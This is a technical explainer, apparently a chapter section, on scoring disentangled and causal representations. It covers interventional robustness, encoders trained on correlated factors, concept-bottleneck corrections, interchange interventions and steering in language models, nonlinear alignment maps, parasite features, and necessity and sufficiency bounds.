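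If each learned variable depends on only one latent variable, the one that depends on the shared latent variable has a difference of exactly 0, which the classifier can easily detect. The classifier can also identify the shared variable in the mixed code, by which difference is larger. When pairs share z1, only z2 differs, so the difference in ẑ2 is twice the difference in ẑ1. When they share z2, it is the other way round. The mixed code therefore gets a perfect score of 1.

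Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score in 2018 to correct some failures of the BetaVAE score. The score compares each learned variable's variance when one true latent variable is fixed with its variance over the whole dataset. In the mixed code with independent latent variables, fixing z1 leaves ẑ1 with a fifth of its variance and ẑ2 with four fifths. Fixing z2 does the reverse, so this score is also 1.

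Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that the BetaVAE score would be perfect even for a linear transformation of the true factors. An even mixture of two identically distributed variables is an exception. Both learned variables then differ by the same amount whichever true variable the pairs share, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

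### The interventional robustness score

Both of these scores ask only which learned variable moves least. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measure how far it moves. Suppose ẑ_l is meant to capture z_i, and treat all the other latent variables as nuisance variables. The *post-interventional disagreement* (PIDA) is the shift in ẑ_l when someone sets the nuisance variables to b while z_i stays at a:

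PIDA(a, b) = | E[ẑ_l | do(z_i = a)] − E[ẑ_l | do(z_i = a, others = b)] |

E is the average, and "do" marks a value set by intervention. The evaluator takes the largest PIDA over all settings b, then averages these maxima over the values a. The result, EMPIDA, is in the units of ẑ_l, so Suter and colleagues divide it by the largest distance between ẑ_l and its overall average when all the latent variables are free to change. The *interventional robustness score* (IRS) is

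IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / (largest distance of ẑ_l from its overall average)

A score of 1 means that changing the nuisance variables never changes ẑ_l. To score a whole code, the evaluator computes each learned variable's IRS for every z_i and keeps the highest. The code's score is the average of these values, weighted by each learned variable's largest distance from its mean. The full definition also allows for groups of variables, such as two learned variables that encode an angle by its sine and cosine.

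If z1 and z2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1, there are nine combinations, each rendered as one image. In the mixed code, the three images with z1 = −1 have ẑ1 values of −3, −2 and −1, which average −2 and lie at most 1 from that average. The largest distance is also 1 for z1 = 0 and z1 = 1, so EMPIDA is 1. Over all nine images, ẑ1 averages 0 and reaches 3, so its IRS for z1 is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Its IRS for z2 is 0.33, because z1 can shift it by 2. The score for ẑ1 is the higher of these values, 0.67. By symmetry, ẑ2 has the same score, so the code's IRS is also 0.67.

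The next table compares the three scores for independent latent variables that range evenly from −1 to 1, with unlimited data.

| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ1 = exp(z1), ẑ2 = exp(z2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed code | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| z1 twice | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

IRS is the only one of the three that ranks the mixed code between a separated code and an even mixture. The even mixture gets 0.50 instead of 0 because a single nuisance variable can account for only half of the learned variable's range. With ten latent variables, an even mixture would score 0.10, so an IRS of 0.5 is a much better result for ten variables than for two.

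IRS gives a perfect score to the code that outputs z1 twice, even though that code has lost z2. In the extreme case, a learned variable is constant. No intervention moves it, so it is perfectly robust, but its IRS is 0 divided by 0, and the weighting gives it no influence on the overall score. IRS, like DCI disentanglement, therefore has to be interpreted alongside a measure of how much information the code retains.

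Suter and colleagues scored five autoencoders on images with five known factors (shape, scale, orientation and two coordinates). β-TCVAE had the highest IRS, 0.72, but the lowest informativeness, 0.74, and only a few of its learned variables were active. A plain variational autoencoder had the lowest IRS, 0.33, but tied for the highest informativeness, 0.82.

### Worst cases and ranges

IRS can detect rare failures that barely affect a correlation, because it uses the largest shift. Suppose position ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and ẑ1 equals position except at one of 100 equally common hues, where ẑ1 shifts by 1. Its correlation with position is 0.985, but its IRS is 0.50. IRS also detects small effects that add up. In one of the autoencoders, Suter and colleagues found a learned variable that ranked in the top 18% by feature importance and the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom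 4% by IRS. On average it followed scale almost linearly, yet changing position or orientation could change it considerably.

However, IRS doesn't distinguish a rare failure from a constant one. The variable with the jump gets the same 0.50 as an even mixture, although it is correct for 99% of hues. An evaluator who sees a low IRS can plot the learned variable against each nuisance variable, as Suter and colleagues do, to find out which kind of failure caused it.

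The score also depends on the range of values tested. If the evaluator varies z2 only between −0.1 and 0.1 and keeps z1 between −1 and 1, the largest shift in ẑ1 is 0.1 and its largest distance from the average is 2.1. The IRS of ẑ1 rises from 0.67 to 0.95 without any change to the encoder. Gaussian latent variables have no largest value, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff. Papers that report IRS should state the range of every factor.

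### Estimating the effect of an intervention from existing data

If a dataset contains every combination of factors equally often, as the nine images above do, the evaluator doesn't need to render new images. Selecting the images in which a factor has a given value gives the same averages as setting the factor to that value, because the factors are independent.

If the factors are correlated through a common cause, Suter and colleagues reweight the images. Their example is a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. In a milder version, 40 of 50 cubes and 10 of 50 balls might be red, with the rest blue. A learned variable that is 1 for cubes and 0 for balls ignores colour, but its average is 0.8 among red objects and 0.2 among blue ones.

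To estimate the average after painting every object red, each red object gets a weight of 1/(N·p), where N is the number of objects and p is the fraction of objects with the same shape that are red. The 40 red cubes get 1/(100·0.8) = 0.0125 each and the 10 red balls get 1/(100·0.2) = 0.05 each. Cubes and balls then count equally, and the average is 0.5. The same calculation for blue also gives 0.5, so the estimated effect of colour is zero, which is correct.

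Reweighting fails if the dataset contains no red balls, since no weight can replace a missing combination. It also needs a lot of data. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and the evaluator needs images of each one to score a learned variable against all nuisance factors. Suter and colleagues suggest sorting values into fewer, wider bins, but warn that this makes the score less sensitive.

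### Encoders trained on correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to study how correlation in the training data affects the learned variables. One dataset consisted of rendered images of 3D objects, with object size correlated with viewing angle. They measured entanglement for each pair of factors by training decision trees to predict the factors from the learned variables. A pair's score is the level of importance at which the two factors become linked through the same learned variables, so a higher score means the factors are more entangled.

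For size and viewing angle, this score averaged 0.38 under the strongest correlation, compared with 0.08 for models trained on uncorrelated data. The median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller elsewhere, and in images of a robot arm the score for the correlated pair rose only from 0.16 to 0.20.

The training objective favours entanglement here. These autoencoders assume independent learned variables, and Träuble and colleagues prove that if the true factors are dependent, a model that separates them cannot reach the best possible fit to the data. For two Gaussian variables with equal variance and ρ = 0.9, the sum z1 + z2 and the difference z1 − z2 are independent, so a code that outputs those two fits better than one that outputs z1 and z2. The trained models often learned something similar, with one variable following the line along which size and angle rose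 together and another following the direction across it.

To test one model off that line, the researchers gave it combinations of size and angle that had practically zero probability in training. The model reconstructed these images well, and their codes continued the pattern formed by the training images. In the plane of the two learned variables, points of equal size lay along slanted lines instead of parallel to an axis, so changing the size alone would move both learned variables. The learned variables mixed size and angle in a consistent way, so an evaluator could undo the mixing. A linear correction using 100 labelled examples reduced the average pairwise score from 0.38 to 0.17.

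However, the usual scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether the researchers computed them on correlated or independent test data. When the researchers restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, DCI disentanglement did track the entanglement, but the other scores showed little or no trend. Testing on independent data is therefore not enough if the score averages one entangled pair of factors with many well-separated pairs.

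One model's good behaviour on unseen combinations also doesn't guarantee that other models will behave well on them. With ρ = 0.9, z1 and z2 differ by 2 or more in only about eight of a million training images, so training doesn't force the encoder to encode an image with z1 = 1 and z2 = −1 sensibly. IRS includes such rare combinations and takes the worst case. A low value may therefore mean that the encoder mixes the variables everywhere, or only that it fails on images absent from training. Computing IRS once on all combinations and once on only those common in training would distinguish between the two explanations.

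### When one latent variable causes another

Suter and colleagues assume that the factors may share a common cause but do not affect one another. If instead z1 causes z2, with z2 = 0.5·z1 + noise, then raising z1 by 1 also raises z2 by 0.5, unless someone holds z2 fixed. In the mixed code, ẑ1 then rises by 2.5 and ẑ2 by 2, the same misleading slopes as in the regression at ρ = 0.5. A perfect encoder would look entangled as well, because its ẑ2 equals z2 and so correctly rises with it.

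Holding the effect fixed restores the values 2 and 1, but the effect cannot always be held fixed. In the electric circuit, warming the resistor raises its resistance, and the experimenter could keep the resistance constant only by swapping in another resistor. In a simulator, the experimenter can override the equations, but the resulting images may show physically impossible situations.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call an intervention imperfect if the variable's causes keep some influence on it. For example, an experimenter might add 1 to z2 while z1 continues to affect it. The averages of ẑ1 and ẑ2 then rise by 1 and 2, the correct weights of z2. But z1 and z2 are still correlated in the new data, so a regression on those data alone is as misleading as before. With an imperfect intervention, the evaluator therefore has to compare averages before and after it.

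If nobody can intervene, the evaluator can test whether a learned variable still depends on a latent variable once all the other true latent variables are known. Yao and colleagues use these tests to compute T-MEX, the number of results that contradict the claimed structure, so 0 is best. They tested an encoder with one output that should depend only on z1. T-MEX averaged 0.12, where up to 0.1 would be expected by chance from testing at the 5% level. When they deliberately mixed in z2 and z3, T-MEX rose to an average of 2.00, even though the R² values for z2 and z3 fell. T-MEX works for causally related variables, but each test gives only a yes or no, so with enough data a trace of z2 counts as much as an even mixture.

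### Simulated and physical test beds

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers 24 simulated scenes with 3 to 129 latent variables, including people in rooms, colliding objects, robots and road traffic. Researchers can change the causal graph and record which variables they intervened on. Chen and colleagues used three physics scenes to test four methods that learn without labels, and scored them with MCC and R². The table gives averages over the scenes.

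| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true latent variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods kept most of the information but had a low MCC. Their learned variables could each mix several factors, or each could be a nonlinear distortion of a single factor, which would also lower the MCC because Chen and colleagues use Pearson correlation. An intervention score could distinguish these cases, because a learned variable that changes with only one factor is distorted but not mixed. The simulator makes such a test possible, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

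The data also broke some of the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change relies on differences between groups of images. If n latent variables differ between the groups, it needs at least 2n + 1 groups, but only four were available. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough groups, the method's MCC clearly improved. A low score on the original scenes is therefore evidence of how the method performs on unsuitable data, not evidence against its theorem.

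Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, use a physical light tunnel containing a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. They set five inputs (the three LED brightness levels and the polarizer angles θ1 and θ2) and try to recover them from the images and sensor readings. The polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a small constant. If the polarizers start aligned, turning one by 60 degrees cuts the squared cosine from 1 to 1/4, while turning both by 60 degrees leaves it unchanged. Only reflections at the edge of the image show the individual angles.

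To test a method called Contrastive CRL, Gamella and colleagues collected 10,000 images without intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions that shifted the mean of one input. They then repeated the experiment with images from a simulator given the same inputs. The MCC was 0.891 on the simulated images and 0.285 on the real ones. The inferred causal graph had 2.0 errors on the simulated images and 7.6 on the real ones, and a causal graph of five variables has at most ten edges. The real images contain the information needed to recover the inputs, since a simple network trained with the true inputs as labels could do so. Gamella and colleagues attribute the gap to noise from the flickering lamp and the sensors, which their simulator leaves out.

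They stress that a method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complex ones, but that success would not show that it works elsewhere. They also chose the causal relations between the inputs, so the experiment tests assumptions about how inputs become images, not about how real causes are related. Other papers use the tunnel for different questions. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026), for instance, trains classifiers in two of the tunnel's settings and tests them in a third.

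Gamella and colleagues also used interventions to produce training data, not to score the result. Computing IRS in the tunnel would require several images per setting, because IRS uses the largest shift in the output, and with one image per setting that shift includes the largest noise. For example, suppose a perfect encoder's output ranges from −1 to 1, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the evaluator tests 1,000 nuisance settings for each value of the encoded variable and takes one image of each, noise alone lowers the encoder's IRS to about 0.74. Averaging 25 images per setting raises it to 0.94.

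## Changing a learned variable and watching the output

An intervention can also start from the learned variables. The evaluator overwrites ẑ1, runs the rest of the model, and checks what changes in the output. The output may be an image, the answer of a concept bottleneck model, or the next word of a language model.

*Effect* measures how far the intended property moves, and *isolation* measures how well the other properties stay fixed. In the mixed code, z1 = (2·ẑ1 − ẑ2)/3 and z2 = (2·ẑ2 − ẑ1)/3. If the decoder, the part of the model that turns a code back into an image, inverts the encoder, then raising ẑ1 by 1 with ẑ2 fixed moves position by 2/3 and brightness by −1/3. An evaluator who tested only effect would accept ẑ1 as a control for position, although raising it also dims the ball. A variable that the decoder ignores would pass a test of isolation alone, because changing it has no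 effect on the image.

A learned variable can match one latent variable exactly and still affect another when it is changed. Suppose z1 is position, z2 is brightness, and the code is ẑ1 = z1 and ẑ2 = z1 + z2. Because ẑ1 is an exact copy of position, its correlation with position and its IRS are both 1. But the decoder computes brightness as ẑ2 − ẑ1, so raising ẑ1 by 1 with ẑ2 fixed also lowers brightness by 1. Raising ẑ2 changes only brightness, even though ẑ2 has a correlation of 0.707 with each latent variable if they are independent with equal variance.

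### Correcting the concepts of a bottleneck model

For concept bottleneck models, evaluators plot accuracy against the number of concepts an expert has corrected, from none to all. The lower x-ray grading error that Koh and colleagues found after two corrections is one point on such a curve.

The curve depends on the order of the corrections. Suppose three independent concepts are each present in half of the images, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. The model applies this rule to its predicted concepts, but it gets the first wrong in 30% of images and the second in 10%, and it never gets the third wrong. If the errors are independent, its accuracy is as follows.

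| Order of correction | None corrected | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least reliable concept first | 0.815 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0.815 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Most reliable concept first | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.85 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same model, so curves from two papers are comparable only if both used the same order. A real user doesn't know which predictions are wrong and has to choose which to correct using a proxy, such as the model's uncertainty. Some later models take corrections into account during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* includes one of these among its baselines, an "intervention-aware" version of the concept embedding model. The paper notes that the ordinary version needs extra regularization before corrections work well.

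A rising curve does not rule out leakage. In the earlier bird model, the wing output is 0.9 or 0.7 for dark wings and 0.3 or 0.1 for light ones, with the higher value of each pair for hooked beaks. If the species predictor uses only whether this output exceeds 0.5, the leaked beak information never affects the answer. Correcting wrong wing outputs then raises accuracy just as it would in a model without leakage.

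The curve falls when the predictor relies on the leak. Suppose the answer is "yes" for birds with dark wings or a hooked beak, and the predictor answers "yes" whenever the wing output exceeds 0.2. It classifies every bird correctly because the wing output also leaks the beak's shape. If an expert replaces the wing outputs with the true values of 1 and 0, the predictor gets every light-winged bird with a hooked beak wrong, and accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw corrections hurt performance in models with a high OIS and NIS. A good curve, however, shows only that the answer doesn't depend much on any information the concepts leak.

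The design of the bottleneck influences both effect and isolation. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a side channel that carries information past the concepts makes corrections less effective, and predicting the concepts one after another makes them less disentangled. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when 2·c + r is positive, where c is a concept with value 0 or 1 and r comes from the side channel. If r is −3, the expert can't change the answer by correcting c, however accurately the model has learned the concept. In a model that predicts concepts in sequence, correcting an early concept can also change later ones. This may improve the answer if the concepts are related, but the correction is then no longer isolated to one concept.

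### Combining two images

The triplet test checks every factor, whereas accuracy curves record only the final answer. It comes from CITRIS, a 2022 method by Lippe and colleagues for learning causal variables from image sequences with interventions. The evaluator encodes two images, takes the learned variables for some factors from the first and the rest from the second, and decodes the combination into a third image. A separate network, trained on labelled images, then estimates all the factors in the third image. The evaluator compares these estimates with the values the image should have inherited.

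In the mixed code, a ball with z = (1, 0) has the code (2, 1), and a ball with z = (0, 1) has the code (1, 2). Combining ẑ1 from the first with ẑ2 from the second gives (2, 2), which decodes to z = (2/3, 2/3) instead of the correct (1, 1).

If the latent variables are independent with variance 1, the mean squared error of each factor over many pairs of images is 10/9, compared with 1 for always guessing the average. The R² of the combined images is −0.11, although the mixed code has an ordinary R² of 1 and an MCC of 0.894. At ρ = 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99 but the R² of the combined images falls to −0.91. Because the test combines factors from unrelated images, correlation between the factors doesn't make the mixing harder to detect.

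The evaluator needs to know which learned variables belong to which factor. Fokkema and colleagues mention work by Lippe and colleagues in which a causal variable can have several dimensions. The evaluator then has to take the whole group of learned variables from the other image, because taking only half would produce a contradictory code even if the encoder separates the factors perfectly.

### Swapping and steering in language models

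In a language model, evaluators usually intervene on a *hidden state*, the vector that one layer passes to the next. In an *interchange intervention*, they replace part of the hidden state with the same part of the hidden state from another input. They can also *steer* the model by setting one feature of the hidden state to a chosen value, usually a high one.

*Ravel* (2024) was an early benchmark for both effect and isolation. It compared how well different methods separate concepts that share the same neurons in Llama2-7B. The best-performing method searches for representations spread over many neurons and trains them on several causal criteria at once.

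Suppose an evaluator wants to change the continent that a model gives for a city without changing the language. If the intervention changes the continent as intended in 80 of 100 cases and preserves the language in 60 of 100, its effect score is 0.8 and its isolation score is 0.6. Averaging the two scores can give a useless intervention 0.5. Doing nothing gets that average from an effect of 0 and an isolation of 1, and swapping in another city's entire hidden state gets it from an effect of 1 and an isolation of 0 if the two cities differ in language.

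### Do correlational scores predict steering?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar that labels each one for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. To test whether correlated concepts cause problems, they also made training sets in which positive sentiment and the science domain were correlated to a chosen degree.

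They studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, mostly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a hidden state as a longer list of features, only some of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them. DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for all types of sparse autoencoder, but completeness was low. Most features therefore predicted only one concept, while each concept was spread over several features. Predicting a concept about as well as possible generally took around ten features.

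Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might not change its own concept but would not affect the others. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they found the feature that correlated most with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

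*Selectivity* is the effect of steering a feature on its intended value, divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other concepts. *Independence* is the same effect divided by the sum of the effects on that value from steering the other concepts' features. Higher is better for both, and neither has an upper limit. The table gives the averages, where ρ is the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the autoencoder's training data.

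| Autoencoder | ρ | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

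(ReLU and Top-K autoencoders differ in how they keep features inactive. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of sentences.)

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. But with eleven concept values, a feature's selectivity adds up seven to nine side effects, so a feature that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The ReLU features score 0.25 to 0.31, which means their average side effect is very roughly half the intended effect, about the same as in the mixed code. For the best Top-K result, 0.84, the average side effect is about 15% of the intended effect.

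High disentanglement therefore did not predict selective steering, and gave at most a hint about which method to prefer. Top-K and sparse shift autoencoders had the best or nearly the best MCC among the sparse autoencoders, and Top-K was also the most selective in all four comparisons. But on Pythia at ρ = 0.1, sparse shift features were no more selective than ReLU features.

This result is consistent with the theory behind the DCI scores, which guarantees recovery of the separate variables only if completeness is also high, and here it was low. The code with ẑ1 = z1 and ẑ2 = z1 + z2 suggests how the mismatch can arise. A feature's correlation with a variable depends on how the encoder computes the feature, while the effect of steering depends on how the decoder uses it. For example, a feature may respond only to tense but also push the hidden state towards positive sentiment.

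Other researchers had found that the features that detect a concept rarely control it. Mueller and colleagues therefore checked whether they had steered the wrong features by repeating the experiment with the features that most affected the classifier's output. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

The strength of the steering may explain part of the interference. At five times a feature's highest activation, the hidden state may be unlike any that the model or the classifier has processed before. The researchers checked that the classifier separates the concepts on ordinary sentences, but it may not do so on steered ones.

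They also steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, and compared the result with the sum of the separate effects. The R² between predicted and actual changes was between 0.98 and 1.00. However, effects can add up perfectly even when each feature changes more than one concept. If one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 3, steering both may raise sentiment by 2.5 and tense by 4.

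### When swaps succeed too easily

Researchers also use swaps to test whether a network computes its answers by a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether x1 = x2 and x3 = x4 have the same truth value. The proposed algorithm stores whether x1 = x2 in a variable v. Take a first input where both pairs are equal, so the answer is "yes", and a second where x1 and x2 differ. If the algorithm runs on the first input with v from the second, its answer changes to "no". The researcher makes the same swap in the network, replacing the part of the hidden state that supposedly encodes v, and checks whether the network's answer also changes. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

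The relevant part of the hidden state is rarely a set of individual neurons, so researchers train an invertible *alignment map* that transforms the hidden state into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates, then apply the inverse map. Most work allows only linear maps, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions:

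1. There are countably many possible inputs.
2. Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The neurons can be grouped to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The map can succeed by computing the answer itself. Suppose a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then states that Kristi gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's internal variable records whether the giver was introduced first or second. Because every input has its own hidden state, a complex enough map can work out both names and the giver from that state, and store the giver's position separately from the names. After a swap, the map can compute the correct name and return a hidden state that makes the network produce it. In this case, the network itself only stores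 the input and produces a word.

In the experiments, the maps were either linear or small invertible neural networks. On the comparison task, the linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network encodes the two comparisons. With the nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing if the answers are balanced.

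On the task with names, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A nonlinear map reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The theorem doesn't apply to the untrained models, because they can't solve the task, so the problem occurs in more cases than the theorem covers.

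Flexible maps sometimes fail, though. For an algorithm that copies the first input, accuracy stayed at about 50%, probably because the map was too small. More importantly, the map for the names task failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses such failures to reply to the theorem. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map, however contrived, gives a researcher control over the network. But it argues that not every such implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs. If we explain a child's ability to match shapes and faces by a general concept of sameness, the child should also be able to match arrows. The paper's evidence includes a study in which variables found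 with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

This reply is convincing against maps that work like lookup tables. An evaluator can test for such maps by keeping whole kinds of input, such as particular names, out of the map's training data. Training an equally complex map on a network with random weights provides a baseline. Linear maps did better on this second check in the names task, since they came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. But they were sometimes more accurate on the task than the network itself, so even a linear map may contribute some of the computation.

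Linear maps can fail in another way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model. A swap can still make gender seem to control the verb.

For example, suppose the hidden state has two coordinates. The first is the unused gender neuron, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second determines the verb, and the model chooses "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their second coordinate is −0.5, and their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If the map swaps only the component along the diagonal between the two axes, moving that component from "woman" to "man" adds (1, 1) to the state of "man". The state becomes (0, 0.5), so the model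 now chooses "are". The intervention changes the verb, but through a path that the model never uses, since gender does not affect the second coordinate in ordinary sentences.

Sutter and colleagues report that the usual search method, restricted to linear maps, also found such "parasite features" in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Testing on new inputs may not expose them. In the constructed example, the swap works equally well for "king" and "queen" if their hidden states follow the same pattern. Changing the two coordinates separately is more informative, because changing the gender neuron alone has no effect, and the coordinate that controls the verb is the same for "man" and "woman". Swapping between two sentences about women also exposes this example. The swap changes nothing, so the model still chooses "is", but the supposed algorithm requires "are".

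In a related case, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swaps can create an illusion by using directions that are inactive on ordinary inputs. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under their definition. The parasite example avoids part of this dispute because the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that even if a model and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, we can't infer from this where the model represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a further condition, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own separate part of the model.

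### Low scores from a good representation

A low effect doesn't prove that a learned variable is unrelated to its latent variable. If an encoder stores brightness in both ẑ2 and ẑ3 and the decoder averages them, raising ẑ2 alone by 1 raises brightness by only 1/2. With ten equal copies, brightness would rise by only 1/10. The sparse autoencoders in the study by Mueller and colleagues may be an example, since they spread each concept over several features. Changing all of a concept's features together would show whether redundancy causes the low effect.

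The change may also be too small to alter a discrete output. Suppose a model gives the past tense log-odds of −3, a probability of about 5%. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to about 27%, but the present tense is still more likely. An evaluator who counts only changed answers would miss this effect, which is substantial when measured in log-odds.

With images, errors in an intervention score may come from the decoder or from the network that estimates the factors. If the decoder blurs small objects, for example, the network may be unable to estimate their hue from any decoded image, whether or not the encoder separated hue from position. Measuring the factors in reconstructions made without an intervention shows how much of the error the intervention did not cause.

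Stronger interventions can make a weak effect visible, but they also move the model further from the states that occurred in training. It is therefore better to try several strengths and plot the side effects against the intended effect. In the mixed code, brightness falls by half as much as position rises at every strength. If side effects appear only at high strengths, the encoder may have separated the variables well, and the side effects may come from moving the model too far from its training states.

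## Testing whether a learned variable is necessary and sufficient

Overwriting ẑ1 and watching the output shows whether ẑ1 affects it, but not whether the output needs ẑ1 or whether ẑ1 alone is enough. For this causal question, researchers can use the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which measures how often an outcome would occur with a cause but not without it. Researchers also use "necessary" and "sufficient" for questions about information and structure. Minimality and sufficiency scores measure whether a learned variable contains all the information about one latent variable and nothing else. T-MEX tests structure by counting how often learned variables depend on the wrong latent variables or fail to depend on the right ones.

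### PNS and its bounds

Suppose an outcome occurs in 90% of cases when we set a cause to present and in 20% when we set it to absent. Each case belongs to one of four types. Let q be the unknown share of cases in which the cause prevents the outcome.

| Type of case | Outcome with the cause | Outcome without it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause produces the outcome | yes | no | 0.7 + q |
| The outcome occurs anyway | yes | yes | 0.2 − q |
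| The outcome never occurs | no | no | 0.1 − q |
| The cause prevents the outcome | no | yes | q |

PNS is the share in the first row. Since no share can be negative, q lies between 0 and 0.1, and PNS lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If the cause never prevents the outcome, q is 0 and PNS is exactly 0.7. In general, with y for the outcome and c for the cause,

P(y | do(c)) − P(y | do(not c)) ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y | do(c)), P(not y | do(not c))]

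and the lower bound is 0 if the difference is negative.

A larger medical trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But if the cause is a learned variable and the rest of the model is deterministic, the evaluator can run every input with both values of that variable and count the cases in the first row.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured separately. Among cases with both the cause and the outcome, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which removing the cause would prevent the outcome. Among cases with neither, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which adding the cause would produce the outcome. If the cause is assigned at random, PN in the example is PNS/0.9, between 0.78 and 0.89, and PS is PNS/0.8, between 0.875 and 1.

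### Applying PNS to a representation

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, apply these probabilities to the features an encoder extracts from images. The outcome is the label annotators give an image. A feature for a dog's face has a high PS, because adding a dog's face to another picture makes annotators label it "dog". Grass may correlate strongly with that label, but adding grass does not produce it. A feature that is on only if the image shows both a dog's face and four legs has a low PN, because removing one leg switches the feature off but annotators still label the image "dog".

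These interventions change the image, not the model. Wang and Jordan imagine altering the pixels until the encoder returns a chosen value, while the overall design of the image stays the same. A high PNS therefore means that the feature determines the annotators' label, but not that a later part of the model uses the learned variable.

They multiply the PNS values of all the images to get a PNS for the whole dataset. If each image has a PNS of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten images and 0.00003 for 100, so the product can only be used to compare representations on datasets of the same size. They also define a conditional PNS for each learned variable, calculated with the other learned variables held fixed. If the label depends on ẑ1, and ẑ2 is ẑ1 plus a little noise, the pair has a high PNS but ẑ2 has a low conditional PNS.

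An ordinary dataset contains no altered images, so Wang and Jordan estimate only the lower bound. They assume that nothing outside the image influences both its pixels and its label, which is reasonable if annotators see only the image. They also need three further conditions:

- *Pinpointability:* one can compute from the image the hidden common cause that makes its pixels vary together.
- *Positivity:* whatever the value of that common cause, the pixels on which the feature depends can still take all their values.
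- *Observability:* every combination of values of those pixels can occur in the data.

To compute the bound, the evaluator fits a model of the common cause, estimates its value for each image, and then predicts the label from the learned variables and the common cause together. Wang and Jordan illustrate this with 1,000 simulated images of five strongly correlated pixels. They accept pinpointability because the remaining variance of the common cause is below 0.01 for every image, a threshold they call subjective.

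The conditions are hard to meet for a deep network, whose learned variables usually depend on every pixel. Neighbouring pixels largely determine one another, so most combinations of pixel values never occur in real images. The conditions also fail if two features always occur together. If every dog in a dataset stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, we cannot tell from the data which feature determines the label, and we cannot estimate the bound for either.

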